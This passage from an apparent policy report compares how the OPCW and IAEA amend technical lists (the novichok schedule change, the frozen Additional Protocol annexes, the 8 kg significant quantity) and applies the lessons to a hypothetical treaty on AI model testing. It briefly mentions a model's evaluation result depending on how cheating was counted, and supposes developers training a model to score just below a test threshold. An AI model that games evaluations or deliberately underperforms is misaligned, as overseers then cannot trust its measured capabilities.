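The Conference decides questions of procedure by simple majority. On questions of substance, the OPCW explains, members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and seeks a compromise, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. That would be 129 votes if all 193 members voted. The Council's rules, as summarised by the OPCW, also require a simple majority on procedure and two thirds on substance, or 28 of its 41 members. In practice, the Council mostly works by consensus. De Guttry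 saw a similar mixture of consensus and voting, then under discussion for the Council, as a compromise between the Soviet Union, which preferred consensus, and Western states, which preferred majority votes.

States also excluded some rules from the fast route. They cannot use it to change Part X of the Verification Annex, which governs challenge inspections, or the definitions that relate only to those inspections. In a challenge inspection, one member demands that inspectors visit a site in another member's territory at short notice, and the Council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters majority. The fast route also cannot change two sections of the Confidentiality Annex, which contain the principles for handling secret information and the measures that protect sensitive sites during inspections. Governments that accepted inspectors into their military and industrial sites could therefore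 be fairly sure that nobody would later widen that access by treating it as a technical change.

### The novichok amendment

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergey Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly studied during the Cold War. It was not on any of the convention's schedules. Kelle, a former OPCW official, describes what followed in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. Britain told the Council that Russia was highly likely to be behind the attack, and Russia denied it. Several laboratories working independently for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. A second exposure, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, killed one person.

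The OPCW had known of rumours about novichoks for years. Its Scientific Advisory Board considered them in 2011 but had no information that could confirm what they were. After the Salisbury poisonings, Guatemala was the first to mention the procedure for changing the lists, on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later Russia itself recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft. But only a member state can make a formal proposal, and none did until 16 October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1.

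A family is a description of a molecule in which certain parts can vary. Kelle counts about 300 billion possible combinations from four such variable parts, even without ring-shaped parts. The three governments were therefore trying to cover many related poisons as well as the one used in Salisbury. The proposal meant stricter treatment for some of the simpler variants, which were already on Schedule 2.

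The Director-General's evaluation, dated 14 December, found no obstacle. On 14 January 2019 the Council recommended the proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it, so the recommendation went through. The Russian mission in the Netherlands called the proposal politically motivated (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*).

Russia had meanwhile submitted a five-element package on 29 November 2018, which the Council voted to reject on 25 February 2019. Under the silence rule, the approval of the joint proposal and the rejection of Russia's package would both become final unless someone objected. On 9 April, a few days before the period for the joint proposal ended, Russia objected to the approval of that proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's package. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference,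 which shows that one objection can revive a rejected proposal as well as hold up an approved one.

The Conference adopted both decisions together, by consensus. Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, dates the adoption to 28 November, but the decisions, in Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), are dated 27 November. Kelle says the new entries took effect on 20 June 2020, but the OPCW (2019) notice that Kelle cites gives 7 June, 180 days after the Director-General notified the members.

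| Stage | Ended on | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and Council recommendation, from 16 October 2018 | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Silence until Russia's objection | 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| Negotiation and wait for the Conference | 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| Notification of members | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Wait until entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 180 |
| Total | | 600 |

If nobody had objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect after about 360 days, in October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by roughly eight months. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, observed that the two-thirds rule had let Russia delay the OPCW's work but not halt it (FDD 2021). The Council and the Director-General used nearly all the time the treaty gave them, despite a recent death and considerable diplomatic pressure. The formal proposal came 226 days after the Salisbury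 attack, so the whole response took 826 days.

Some governments needed more time to change their own laws. Australia's amended regulations took effect on 7 June 2020, the same day as the new entries (DFAT, *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*), but the United States, which had co-sponsored the proposal, published its matching rule on 7 January 2021 (Justia, 2021).

### How a technical finding shaped the bargain

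The secretariat had no vote, but one of its findings had a large effect on the outcome. The Director-General found that four of the five elements in Russia's package met the criteria for Schedule 1. According to Kelle, the fifth, a group of 14 substances, did not, though Sanders-Zakre reports only that it might not. A Canadian diplomat said that Russia refused to remove it. Because Russia had submitted the five elements as a package, the Council rejected them all. The Russian embassy blamed the rejection on politics.

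The finding allowed the Western states to reject the package on technical grounds. It also made it harder for them to keep opposing the other four elements, because the same evaluation had cleared those. Russia proposed merging its list with the joint proposal, but the three sponsors refused. After consultations that included the secretariat, Russia submitted a modified proposal without the fifth element on 24 September 2019. The Conference decided on the modified text under the procedure already in progress, so Russia did not need a new evaluation or Council recommendation.

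Two of the four remaining Russian elements mostly repeated parts of the joint proposal. A third added one more substance. The fourth covered chemicals unrelated to novichoks that the US Army had patented in the 1980s. Russia could therefore tell its public that the OPCW would now monitor American inventions too, though no source gives this as its reason for proposing them. Kimball reports that once the other states had accepted Russia's proposal, Russia stopped opposing theirs.

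The sponsors could probably have won a vote, but they apparently preferred to give Russia part of what it wanted, perhaps because Russia would find it harder to dispute a list it had helped to write. The secretariat could make this bargain easier only because the treaty already contained criteria for Schedule 1. Without them, states could have treated its opinion on the fifth element as just another political view.

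The secretariat also had some influence after the vote. The Convention has no explicit rules on what states must declare when a list changes, so the OPCW's guidance of January 2020 set out four situations and worked out deadlines for each. A state that was already using one of the new chemicals at an undeclared site, and meant to continue in 2021, had until 2 October 2020 to declare the site. For sites it had already declared, the state could report any necessary changes by the same date and keep working, although the ordinary rules require notice 180 days before a change. These choices determined how much disruption the new entries caused, and no government had to vote on them.

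### What the lists still miss

The schedules had stayed the same for 23 years before states added the new entries. In August 2020, about ten weeks after those entries took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok. Like the earlier one, it was not listed when it was used. The OPCW found that its structure combined features of several of the newly added chemicals. One entry covered billions of variants but not this closely related chemical. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long or sophisticated.

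A general ban can cover an unlisted weapon, but somebody still has to prove a violation and be willing to press the case. The Navalny poison was a chemical weapon under the general-purpose criterion, but this did not lead anyone to establish who was responsible. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's judgement, did not address the questions. It also accused France, Germany, Sweden and Britain of misusing the Convention. The following month 55 states repeated the request, but they appear not to have demanded a challenge inspection, which Kelle expected would divide the members further.

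Broad entries also make the lists harder to use. A chemist can check whether a molecule fits the description of a chemical family, but the officials who do most of the daily oversight may not be chemists and often work from lists of names. Kelle mentions software that could do this check for them, but member states would first have to agree on how to evaluate and accept it.

The novichok change may still be the only one. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the Convention, describes the 2024 edition of an OPCW handbook with data up to the end of 2023. The handbook covers 2,236 chemicals declared by states, including 84 Schedule 1 chemicals "newly added" to the annex. This wording suggests that the 2020 additions were still the newest at that point.

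### Two routes around Article XV

The OPCW can also respond to new chemicals without changing a schedule. For example, it can add to its Central Analytical Database, the reference data that inspectors and laboratories use to identify chemicals in samples. An expert validation group checks new data, and the Council then approves it. Kelle cites two rounds that included data on the new Schedule 1 chemicals. The validation group met in September 2020 and September 2021, and the Council approved new data in March 2021 and March 2022, so a round seems to take about half a year.

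These updates need no silence period and no decision by the Conference. A single Council member can break consensus but cannot block a decision that two thirds support. States accept this lighter procedure because new reference data does not forbid anything or require a new declaration. These additions can still affect how the rules work in practice, because a laboratory may fail to identify a chemical if it has no reference data to compare a sample with.

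The other route is to interpret the treaty. Article II permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and states disagreed about whether police could spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Quinn (2021), in *OPCW*, a summary of the Conference's 2021 session, reports that members voted on an "understanding" that using these chemicals in aerosol form is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. It passed in a roll-call vote, which under the Conference's rules means that it had at least two thirds of the votes and that one objecting state could only force the 24-hour delay and vote against it.

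The members did not have to change an annex, so the 180-day wait in Article XV did not apply. But they also left the text of the Convention unchanged, and it is not clear how far the understanding binds the states that opposed it. South Korea's delegate said the understanding created no obligations and merely identified a shared view. Several states complained during the session that the Conference was abandoning consensus, and some abstained in all four roll-call votes for that reason. A majority that cannot amend a treaty may be tempted to reinterpret it instead, and the states that lose such a vote have good grounds to dispute the result.

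### A general ban on dangerous models

A treaty on AI could combine a general duty with a list in the same way. The duty might bar companies from releasing any model that gives substantial help in causing mass harm, whether or not a test for that ability exists. An annex would list the abilities that companies must test for and set the capability thresholds. Even if the annex left out biological weapons, as the twenty states did, a company that knew its model could help a novice make a pathogen could not defend the release by citing the model's result on the cyber test.

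The chemical rule depends on purpose, however, which would be hard to apply to AI models. A factory makes a batch of a chemical for a few identifiable purposes, and the quantity helps to show whether the stated purpose is true. A model serves millions of people at once, and its developer's purpose is almost always lawful. Drafters would have to define the duty by what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Violations would then be harder to prove, because independent laboratories could agree on the structure of the Salisbury poison, while METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating.

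Companies would also object that a general duty leaves them unsure whether a release is lawful, and that a rival government could accuse them whenever it suited. Promising that any model that passes the listed tests is lawful would address these objections, but it would also permit whatever the list omits, which is what the general-purpose criterion prevents. A compromise might give a company whose model passed every test some protection from penalties, while still letting regulators order it to withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

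Article XV's timetable would be too slow for most of the rules in such an annex. The novichok amendment took nearly twenty months, longer than FrontierMath Tier 4 remained useful. States could shorten the 180-day wait, as Article XV already allows, but even without it, the Council's 90-day review and the 90 days for objections would take half a year. New test items could go through a process like the approval of reference data. An expert group would check their difficulty, and a council would adopt them in batches. But if governments cannot see the items, they would have less basis for approving them than OPCW members have for approving a chemical's reference data.

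Governments with leading AI companies would probably also resist the two-thirds vote. States can accept being outvoted on Schedule 1 partly because its chemicals have little or no civilian use. When Australia prepared to change its regulations, it found nobody in the country interested in producing or using the newly listed chemicals and expected no economic cost. By contrast, an AI model that can break into a network can also find the flaws that the network's owner needs to repair, and companies sell that ability. A lower threshold could take a product worth billions off the market, and most of the loss might fall on the two host states, which together would have two of the twenty votes.

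## The IAEA Additional Protocol and its annexes

The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also have a fast procedure for changing technical lists. Its written rules are simpler than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because they have no silence period and don't let a single state send a change to a conference of all members. The members agreed on the procedure in 1997, and nobody made a formal proposal under it in the next 26 years.

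### What the protocol adds to inspections

About 180 states have safeguards agreements, under which the IAEA checks that they keep all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, which had such an agreement, was running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). The agreement largely confined inspectors to certain points in the facilities Iraq had declared, and gave them little information about the rest of the country.

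The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997 to close this gap. It is a template for the protocol that each state concludes with the agency. The full text is in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). A state with a protocol must declare its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, research that involves no nuclear material, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples of dust, soil or water to look for traces of undeclared work.

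Two annexes extend these duties to industry. Annex I lists 15 activities, nearly all manufacturing, such as making rotor tubes for uranium enrichment centrifuges or control rods for reactors. The last is building hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. Each year the state must describe the "scale of operations" at every location where this work is done. Annex II is a 42-page list of reactors, equipment and non-nuclear materials. Every quarter the state reports what it has exported from this list, how much, when and to where. An importing state must confirm a delivery if the agency asks.

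The two annexes list what states must report to the agency, but they don't forbid anything. The agency's analysts compare the reports with each other and with other information. If one state reports sending centrifuge parts to a neighbour that has declared no enrichment work, the analysts can ask the neighbour about it. Goodman and Stern's *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* says that export records have sometimes helped the agency work out when an activity began and contradicted what it had been told. When a piece of equipment is missing from Annex II, no state has to report exporting it, so the analysts can't make that comparison. An outdated entry in Annex II can also affect Annex I, which defines most of its activities by reference to Annex II.

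### Article 16(b), step by step

States can change either annex under Article 16(b) of the protocol:

1. A member state or the secretariat proposes an amendment.
2. The Board sets up an open-ended working group of experts. "Open-ended" means that any member of the IAEA may take part, whether or not it has a seat on the Board.
3. The group advises the Board, normally by consensus. Goodman and Stern expect it to submit either agreed recommendations or a set of options. Its report has no legal effect.
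4. The Board decides under its normal procedures, and may reject or rewrite what the experts propose.
5. Four months after the Board adopts the change, it binds every state that has a protocol.

The General Conference, where all members meet once a year, has no part in amending the annexes, and no state can exempt itself from an amendment. A single objector in the working group can prevent an agreed recommendation, but the group could still send the Board several options, and the article gives no Board member a veto. The only deadline is that an amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the article sets no time limit for a recommendation, so a working group could debate a new entry for years without breaching the protocol.

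If the Board widens the definition of nuclear material, Article 18 makes the change effective under a state's protocol only once that state accepts it. Governments thus kept individual consent over the material central to the inspection system, although they gave it up for the lists of things to report.

### How 61 states arrived at this procedure

The Board set up a negotiating committee, Committee 24, in June 1996, and 61 states took part. In the second volume of the *Review*, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) reconstruct its debates from the official records. The secretariat had proposed letting the Board add items by a two-thirds vote, with immediate effect. Several governments objected because they were not always on the Board, and their parliaments might resent new duties from a body in which their country had no voice.

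Spain, Mexico, Brazil and Turkey wanted the General Conference to approve changes as well. Egypt, Syria and the Czech Republic wanted a change to apply to a state only after that state had approved it. Finland suggested giving states 90 days to exempt themselves from all or part of a change. Germany warned that separate approvals would be cumbersome and leave states with different rules. The secretariat replied that states increasingly let other bodies modify technical agreements without the consent of every party.

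Belgium said in July that it could not accept a list the Board could change alone. In October, to avoid what it called an "à la carte" protocol, it offered a compromise in which the Board would decide after hearing from a committee of experts open to all members. Germany preferred this to the procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it considered very complicated. Spain and Japan still wanted the General Conference to confirm each change, but did not get their way.

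Austria proposed that the Director General choose the experts, and Germany proposed that the Board choose them. The committee rejected any role for the secretariat in the choice and never discussed what qualifications the experts should have. In practice, each interested state sends its own expert to represent its views, and the text does not prohibit it from sending a diplomat.

For some states the working group is still the only way to take part. The Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, requires a state to belong to an area group before it can sit on the Board. In September 2026 twelve IAEA members belonged to no area group, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. If one of these states has a protocol, the Board can add to the state's duties even though the state has no prospect of a vote.

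The hardest argument over what to list concerned tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The secretariat's draft of Annex I included it. In January 1997 Australia, Algeria, New Zealand and Austria argued for keeping it because thermonuclear weapons need it and because it can boost simpler fission bombs, which a competent beginner might be able to build. Japan, Canada and France insisted on leaving it out. Japan had argued the previous October that nobody can make a hydrogen bomb without first having an atomic bomb, so safeguards that prevented atomic bombs would also prevent hydrogen bombs.

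The secretariat argued for including tritium, beryllium and boron-10, which all have both nuclear and ordinary uses, because their production can indicate that nuclear material is present somewhere. The committee dropped all three. Its chairman encouraged states to report them voluntarily and pointed out that the annexes had a simplified amendment procedure because states would need to review them more often than the rest of the protocol. The supporters of tritium probably found it easier to give way because the annexes could be amended later. But to get tritium added then, they would have to make the same argument again after the protocol had been agreed, when they would have less to bargain with.

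### The list that changed and the copy that didn't

Annex II came from a list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their nuclear export rules. The IAEA had already used the list in 1993 for a voluntary reporting scheme. The secretariat had wanted to use it "as amended from time to time", which would have automatically included every later revision. But many developing countries did not belong to the suppliers' group, and they did not want its decisions to change an IAEA list. The Board therefore reserved the right to approve each change.

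That arrangement worked while the list served only the voluntary scheme. The secretariat proposed updates on 19 October 1994 and 14 February 1996, and the Board approved them in December 1994 and March 1996, each within eleven weeks. The updates stopped once the list became Annex II of a binding protocol, and the secretariat has not proposed any for the voluntary scheme since 1997 either.

Annex II is based on the second revision of the suppliers' guidelines, from 1995. By 2019 the guidelines had reached their fourteenth revision, twelve later. Goodman and Stern count thirteen revisions, starting from the 1993 list. In *Panel Discussion*, a summary of a debate among safeguards specialists at a joint meeting of two professional associations, INMM and ESARDA, Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023) list ten items that the suppliers have added since 1997. These include heat exchangers, special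 valves for centrifuge plants, and systems for turning uranium dioxide into uranium tetrachloride, the feedstock for one method of enrichment. Four of the ten were added in 1997, the year the Board approved the protocol.

Copying the suppliers' current list would not cover everything. Mayhew's *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* describes a study in which the Vienna Center examined 38 technologies and presented 12 as case studies of what the annexes miss or describe badly. One is tritium extraction. Another is the electrorefiner, which is used in newer methods of separating material from spent reactor fuel, because Annex II concentrates on an older chemical process. The entry on coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has since changed, so an exporter could leave out a pump certified to a newer standard. Mayhew also thinks experts might remove the entry on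 nuclear-grade graphite, because the material is now much easier to obtain and reports on it may no longer give the agency much useful information.

The secretariat did try once to start a review of the annexes. In 2005 the Board set up another committee, Committee 25, to look for ways to strengthen safeguards. In 2006 the secretariat suggested to the committee that the Board establish a working group on updating the annexes to reflect newer technology. The committee could not agree on any recommendations, so the suggestion never became a formal proposal under Article 16(b).

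Developments since 2023 are less clear. No later proposal appears to be public, but the Board often works from restricted papers, so it could have begun a discussion without outsiders knowing. The IAEA reports that new protocols entered into force for Timor-Leste and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines between July 2024 and June 2025. If the annexes are still unchanged, these states must report exports of equipment on a list drawn up in the mid-1990s.

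### Why nobody has used the procedure

One explanation is that nobody is required to propose an amendment. Article 16(b) says that the Board "may" amend the annexes, and in 1997 the Board agreed to set up a working group whenever somebody proposed a change, so any of the agency's members could have started the process with a single proposal. The panel observed that member states and the secretariat would each prefer the other to go first. A government that proposes a new entry takes on the diplomatic work and any resentment, while better information benefits the agency and everybody who relies on it. This accounts well for the years without any attempt, but in 2006 the secretariat did go first and was still unsuccessful.

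The need for consensus among state representatives may not be enough to explain Committee 25's failure, because Committee 24 also consisted of state representatives and agreed on the whole protocol, including both annexes, in nine months. Committee 24, however, was working in the aftermath of the shock of Iraq. Mayhew (2023) finds in another paper that safeguards have mostly developed in reaction to outside events, and an ageing equipment list rarely produces such an event. Mayhew and the panel both blame Committee 25's failure on politics. That committee had a broad mandate to strengthen safeguards, so a state that disliked the wider effort had a reason to hold up the annexes too. No working group has met under Article 16(b), so nobody knows whether its experts would have done better.

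The evidence that states fear higher reporting costs is weaker. Rosenthal and colleagues write that negotiators in the 1990s found common ground only by reducing the cost and impact of safeguards, and that this is clearest in what the negotiators left out of the two annexes. Costs therefore mattered when states wrote the lists, but none of the accounts of the later deadlock names a state that refused an update because of them. The panel mentions a different worry, that governments might have to change legal instruments already in force at home. Under Article 16(b), they would not have to ratify an update, but a country that has copied Annex II into its own regulations would still have to amend them. The additional reports would probably be a modest burden for members of the suppliers' group, which already control exports of the ten newer items. Countries outside the group might have to set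 up controls for equipment they had never tracked.

Goodman and Stern say that so much time has passed without an amendment that states now see the supposedly simplified procedure as "a significant hurdle". After a quarter of a century, a government that invokes Article 16(b) will face questions about its motives that a routine update in 1999 would hardly have raised. This helps explain why the annexes remain unchanged, but not why nobody amended them in the first few years. The most important cause seems to be that no one has a duty to start the amendment process, which allowed those early years to pass without an update and gave the procedure time to become controversial.

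### Three proposals for restarting it

Goodman and Stern suggest that the secretariat first explain what it expects to gain from new entries, and that national support programmes, through which members give the agency technical help, check which exports the old list misses. They also suggest updating the voluntary scheme's list before Annex II, because it has its own, easier procedure. The Board has used that procedure twice, so this remedy has the best record. Thirty-five states and the European Union had committed to the scheme by 2022, but few of them were sending reports. An update might therefore be useful practice for amending Annex II without bringing the agency much new data.

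The INMM–ESARDA panel would leave the formal Article 16(b) procedure until almost the end. The secretariat would first talk informally with a small group of countries, mainly those that hold the technology, then gradually include others and brief all members. The Board would set up the formal working group only if support was widespread. This would reduce the risk of another public failure, but it would also let the technology holders shape the draft before anyone else saw it. Developing countries objected in 1993 to taking changes straight from a list written by exporters. The panel advises against raising the matter yet in the General Conference's annual resolution on safeguards, because a new sentence there could reopen the whole negotiated text.

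Mayhew wants the Board to review the annexes regularly, whether or not it expects to change them, and perhaps to make the working group a standing or semi-permanent body. Of these proposals, only his would remove the need for someone to initiate each review. But the Board would first have to decide to adopt it, and someone would have to propose that decision.

### The slower alternative

The IAEA's experience with its own Statute shows why negotiators wanted to avoid ordinary amendments. On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to Article VI that would enlarge the Board. It needs acceptance by two thirds of members. By 12 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), 68 of the required 120 states had accepted it, only four of them since the previous report two years earlier. At that pace the remaining 52 acceptances would take another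 26 years, and the number required rises as new members join.

| Rule to be changed | Who must agree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List for voluntary reporting (1993) | The Board, on a proposal from the secretariat | Two updates, each within eleven weeks |
| Annexes I and II (1997) | The Board, after advice from open-ended expert group | No formal proposal by 2023 |
| Article VI of the Statute | General Conference, then two thirds of all members | 68 of 120 acceptances after nearly 26 years |

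The IAEA publishes a list of the governments that have accepted the stalled Statute amendment, so anyone can see which have not. There is no such list for the annexes, because no state has ever had to take a position on a proposed amendment to them.

### Review dates and automatic triggers for AI tests

A regime would need some way to start revisions to its annex of AI tests, and the simplest is a fixed review date. In the invented regime of twenty states, the treaty could require the scientific panel to report on every test each January and the conference to vote on the report by March. No government would then have to explain why it had asked for a review.

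The Additional Protocol offers slight evidence that a duty of periodic review works. Article 15 requires the Board to approve and periodically review the agency's rules for protecting confidential information, and the Board also asked the Director General to keep those rules up to date. Between November 1997 and February 2002, the secretariat sent the Board four papers on them. The same negotiators included no such duty in Article 16, and the annexes did not change. The comparison is not entirely fair, because governments wanted their secrets protected, while new entries in the annexes would give them more to report.

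Scheduled reviews can also recur without changing anything. The Director General has written 14 reports on the Article VI amendment since 2001, and the General Conference keeps encouraging members to accept it. The value of a review date therefore depends largely on what happens when states review a test and cannot agree. If the old test stays in force, a host state whose leading model passes it can keep it there by prolonging the talks. If the old test expires, a state that would prefer no testing can refuse every replacement. The panel's draft could instead apply provisionally until the conference adopts something else. An objector would then have to offer an alternative, but the panel would gain so much power that governments would fight over its membership, much as they argued in 1996 over who should choose the IAEA's experts.

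Annual reviews may also be too slow. Suppose leading models begin to pass nearly everything one month after a review. The next review is eleven months away. If the panel then takes two months to draft a new specification, the council takes one month to approve it, and the states copy the IAEA's four-month wait, the new test takes effect 18 months after the old one stopped being useful.

An automatic trigger would start the revision when something measurable happens. For example, the treaty could require the panel to begin work on a harder version the day after two companies' models have each taken over 18 of the 20 simulated networks. That would eliminate the eleven months before work begins and cut the delay to seven months. Four of those seven months would be the waiting period, which states could shorten for a new set of networks because companies would have less to prepare than for a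 new reporting duty.

The trigger's effect matters as much as its timing. In 1993 the Board refused to let the suppliers' revisions apply directly to an IAEA list, and states would probably be just as unwilling to adopt automatically whatever a rival's testing institute published. They could more easily accept a trigger that only requires the panel to start work and the council to vote by a set date. If states also wanted the threshold to rise or fall without a vote, they would have to agree on a formula in advance, and a company would then know exactly which results to avoid.

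Even the modest version gives developers a reason to manipulate results. A company that likes the current test could hold back its strongest model, or train it to take 17 networks instead of 18. The treaty could guard against this by letting the panel declare a test stale on other evidence, such as results from models already on the market, but then the trigger would not be purely automatic. The trigger would also miss dangers that the test doesn't cover. In the invented regime, a gap such as the missing test for biological weapons would remain until the next scheduled review.

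## What the IAEA secretariat decides without a treaty change

No one proposed changing the annexes of the Additional Protocol, but the IAEA's staff kept making decisions that needed no amendment. They decide how much missing plutonium or uranium inspections must be able to detect, and how often and how thoroughly to inspect each country. They have kept the same amounts for decades, although prominent physicists told them the amounts were too high. When they changed how they plan inspections, governments questioned them about it for two years.

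### The significant quantity

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign safeguards agreements based on a template called INFCIRC/153. The template gives the aim of inspections as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", a phrase quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The template does not define "significant" or "timely", so the IAEA worked out figures for both.

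The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The amount allows for material a bomb-maker would lose in processing. The IAEA also estimates conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming the necessary plants already exist and work.

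| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The glossary has no legal status, and the agency does not intend it to settle disputes about what an agreement means. A state that diverts 3 kg of plutonium to a weapons programme therefore breaks its agreement, just as it would by diverting 8 kg. The 8 kg figure only sets how closely inspectors look, much as the chemical weapons schedules do.

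The significant quantity affects inspections through a two-part goal for each facility. Inspectors must check enough material to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over the accounting period, even in many small portions. They must also visit often enough to notice if somebody removes a significant quantity all at once, and conversion times determine how often they need to visit. If inspectors visited a store of plutonium oxide once a year, they could arrive eleven months after the plutonium had been made into bomb parts, whereas a state with low-enriched uranium would still have most of the work left to do. The IAEA's model agreement therefore calls for inspectors to concentrate on material from which weapons could readily be made.

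Between 1988 and 1995 the agency turned these goals into the Safeguards Criteria, which set out the checks for each type of facility and how often inspectors should make them. Similar plants received much the same inspections in every country.

### The advisers behind the number

The Director General takes advice on such figures from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), created in 1975. *SAGSI*, a paper by John Carlson, who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, describes one of its first tasks as giving technical meaning to phrases such as "significant quantity" and "timely detection". The group also helped to write the Safeguards Criteria, according to a conference abstract, *The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation* (2014).

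Governments nominate experts for the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), and the Director General chooses among them. The members serve as individuals, but most work for their countries' safeguards authorities, so the secretariat can also learn from their advice what governments are likely to accept. The group has at most 20 members and holds two plenary meetings a year, according to the IAEA's *SAGSI on Nucleus*. The Director General approves its agenda.

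SAGSI's reports go to the Director General and the secretariat, and the secretariat has long declined to share them with the Board. Until 1989 the Board received regular outlines of the group's work. Carlson regrets that so few people can see what SAGSI does, and he would bring back the outlines. But he adds that keeping the reports from an increasingly politicised Board may be "just as well". He also admits that only countries with a national in the group benefit from what members learn about the agency's methods.

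### A call to cut the number to an eighth

In August 1994, soon after German authorities seized smuggled plutonium, two researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked Director General Hans Blix to lower the quantities. They wanted 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg for uranium-235, about an eighth of the existing values. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) sets out their full case.

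The agency had justified its figures by saying they suited a country building its first bomb, and it treated more efficient designs as a special case for established nuclear powers. Cochran and Paine replied that inspections also cover technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany, and that even a beginner could now use half a century of published information. They also argued that a state could collect smaller amounts from several plants, so a prudent agency would set its figure well below the amount needed for one bomb. The United States already applied its strictest controls to its own nuclear companies that held 2 kg or more of plutonium.

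They illustrated the effect with a hypothetical fuel plant that handles about 700 kg of plutonium a year. Each year about 15 kg seems to stay behind in the machinery, and the operator can measure that residue only to within 10 per cent. After five years the residue is 75 kg and the uncertainty 7.5 kg, close to a significant quantity. The agency would not become seriously concerned until then. With a limit of 1 kg, the uncertainty would be too large within a year, and the agency would have to ask the operator to shut down the plant and clean it out.

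Cochran and Paine reprint the replies they received. The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. He said that member states "set the benchmarks" and preferred the higher figures partly because of the cost. The agency spent $68 million a year inspecting nuclear facilities at the time, and Kyd thought lower limits could easily double that.

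Bruno Pellaud, the head of the safeguards department, gave a more guarded answer in September. He wrote that the agency had repeatedly reviewed the quantities, considering the physics, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and each time found too little reason to change them. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any amount, including amounts below 8 kg.

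Pellaud was right about that, but the chance of detecting a small loss can be very low. Suppose a check has a 95 per cent chance of raising the alarm when 8 kg is missing and a 5 per cent chance when nothing is. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the same check catches a loss of 4 kg half the time. It catches a loss of 1 kg only about 11 per cent of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

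Outside experts disagreed about whether to lower the standard and by how much. Richard Garwin, a physicist and longtime adviser to the US government, wanted the plutonium figure cut to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed announcing a lower standard because it was not clear that terrorists could do what skilled designers could. An executive at an American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, which extracted plutonium from spent fuel, suspected that the aim was to shut her industry down. She predicted that refitting every plant to measure smaller amounts would cost too much for anyone to do it.

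### Why 8 kg is still 8 kg

The 2022 glossary still gives the figures that Cochran and Paine criticized. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity:" What It Is and What It Isn't*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. He estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The estimate is rough because conversion times would stay the same, but inspectors would certainly have to monitor smaller stocks and measure more precisely. Moore adds that the agency is chronically short of money, which makes any change to the quantities politically charged for its members.

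Kyd said the member states set the figures, while Pellaud described a conclusion the agency had reached itself. Both accounts are probably partly true. The staff could have written a new number into their working documents without any state ratifying it, but they could not have carried out the extra inspections without money from the governments that preferred the old number.

Cost was therefore probably the main obstacle, though the experts' disagreement also made it easier to do nothing. The choice between 1, 4 and 8 kg depends on whether the agency should expect a novice or an experienced weapons designer, and on how much its members will pay to reduce the risk. The staff could not settle either question with physics, and by leaving the number unchanged they avoided answering them in public.

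### Inspections made to measure

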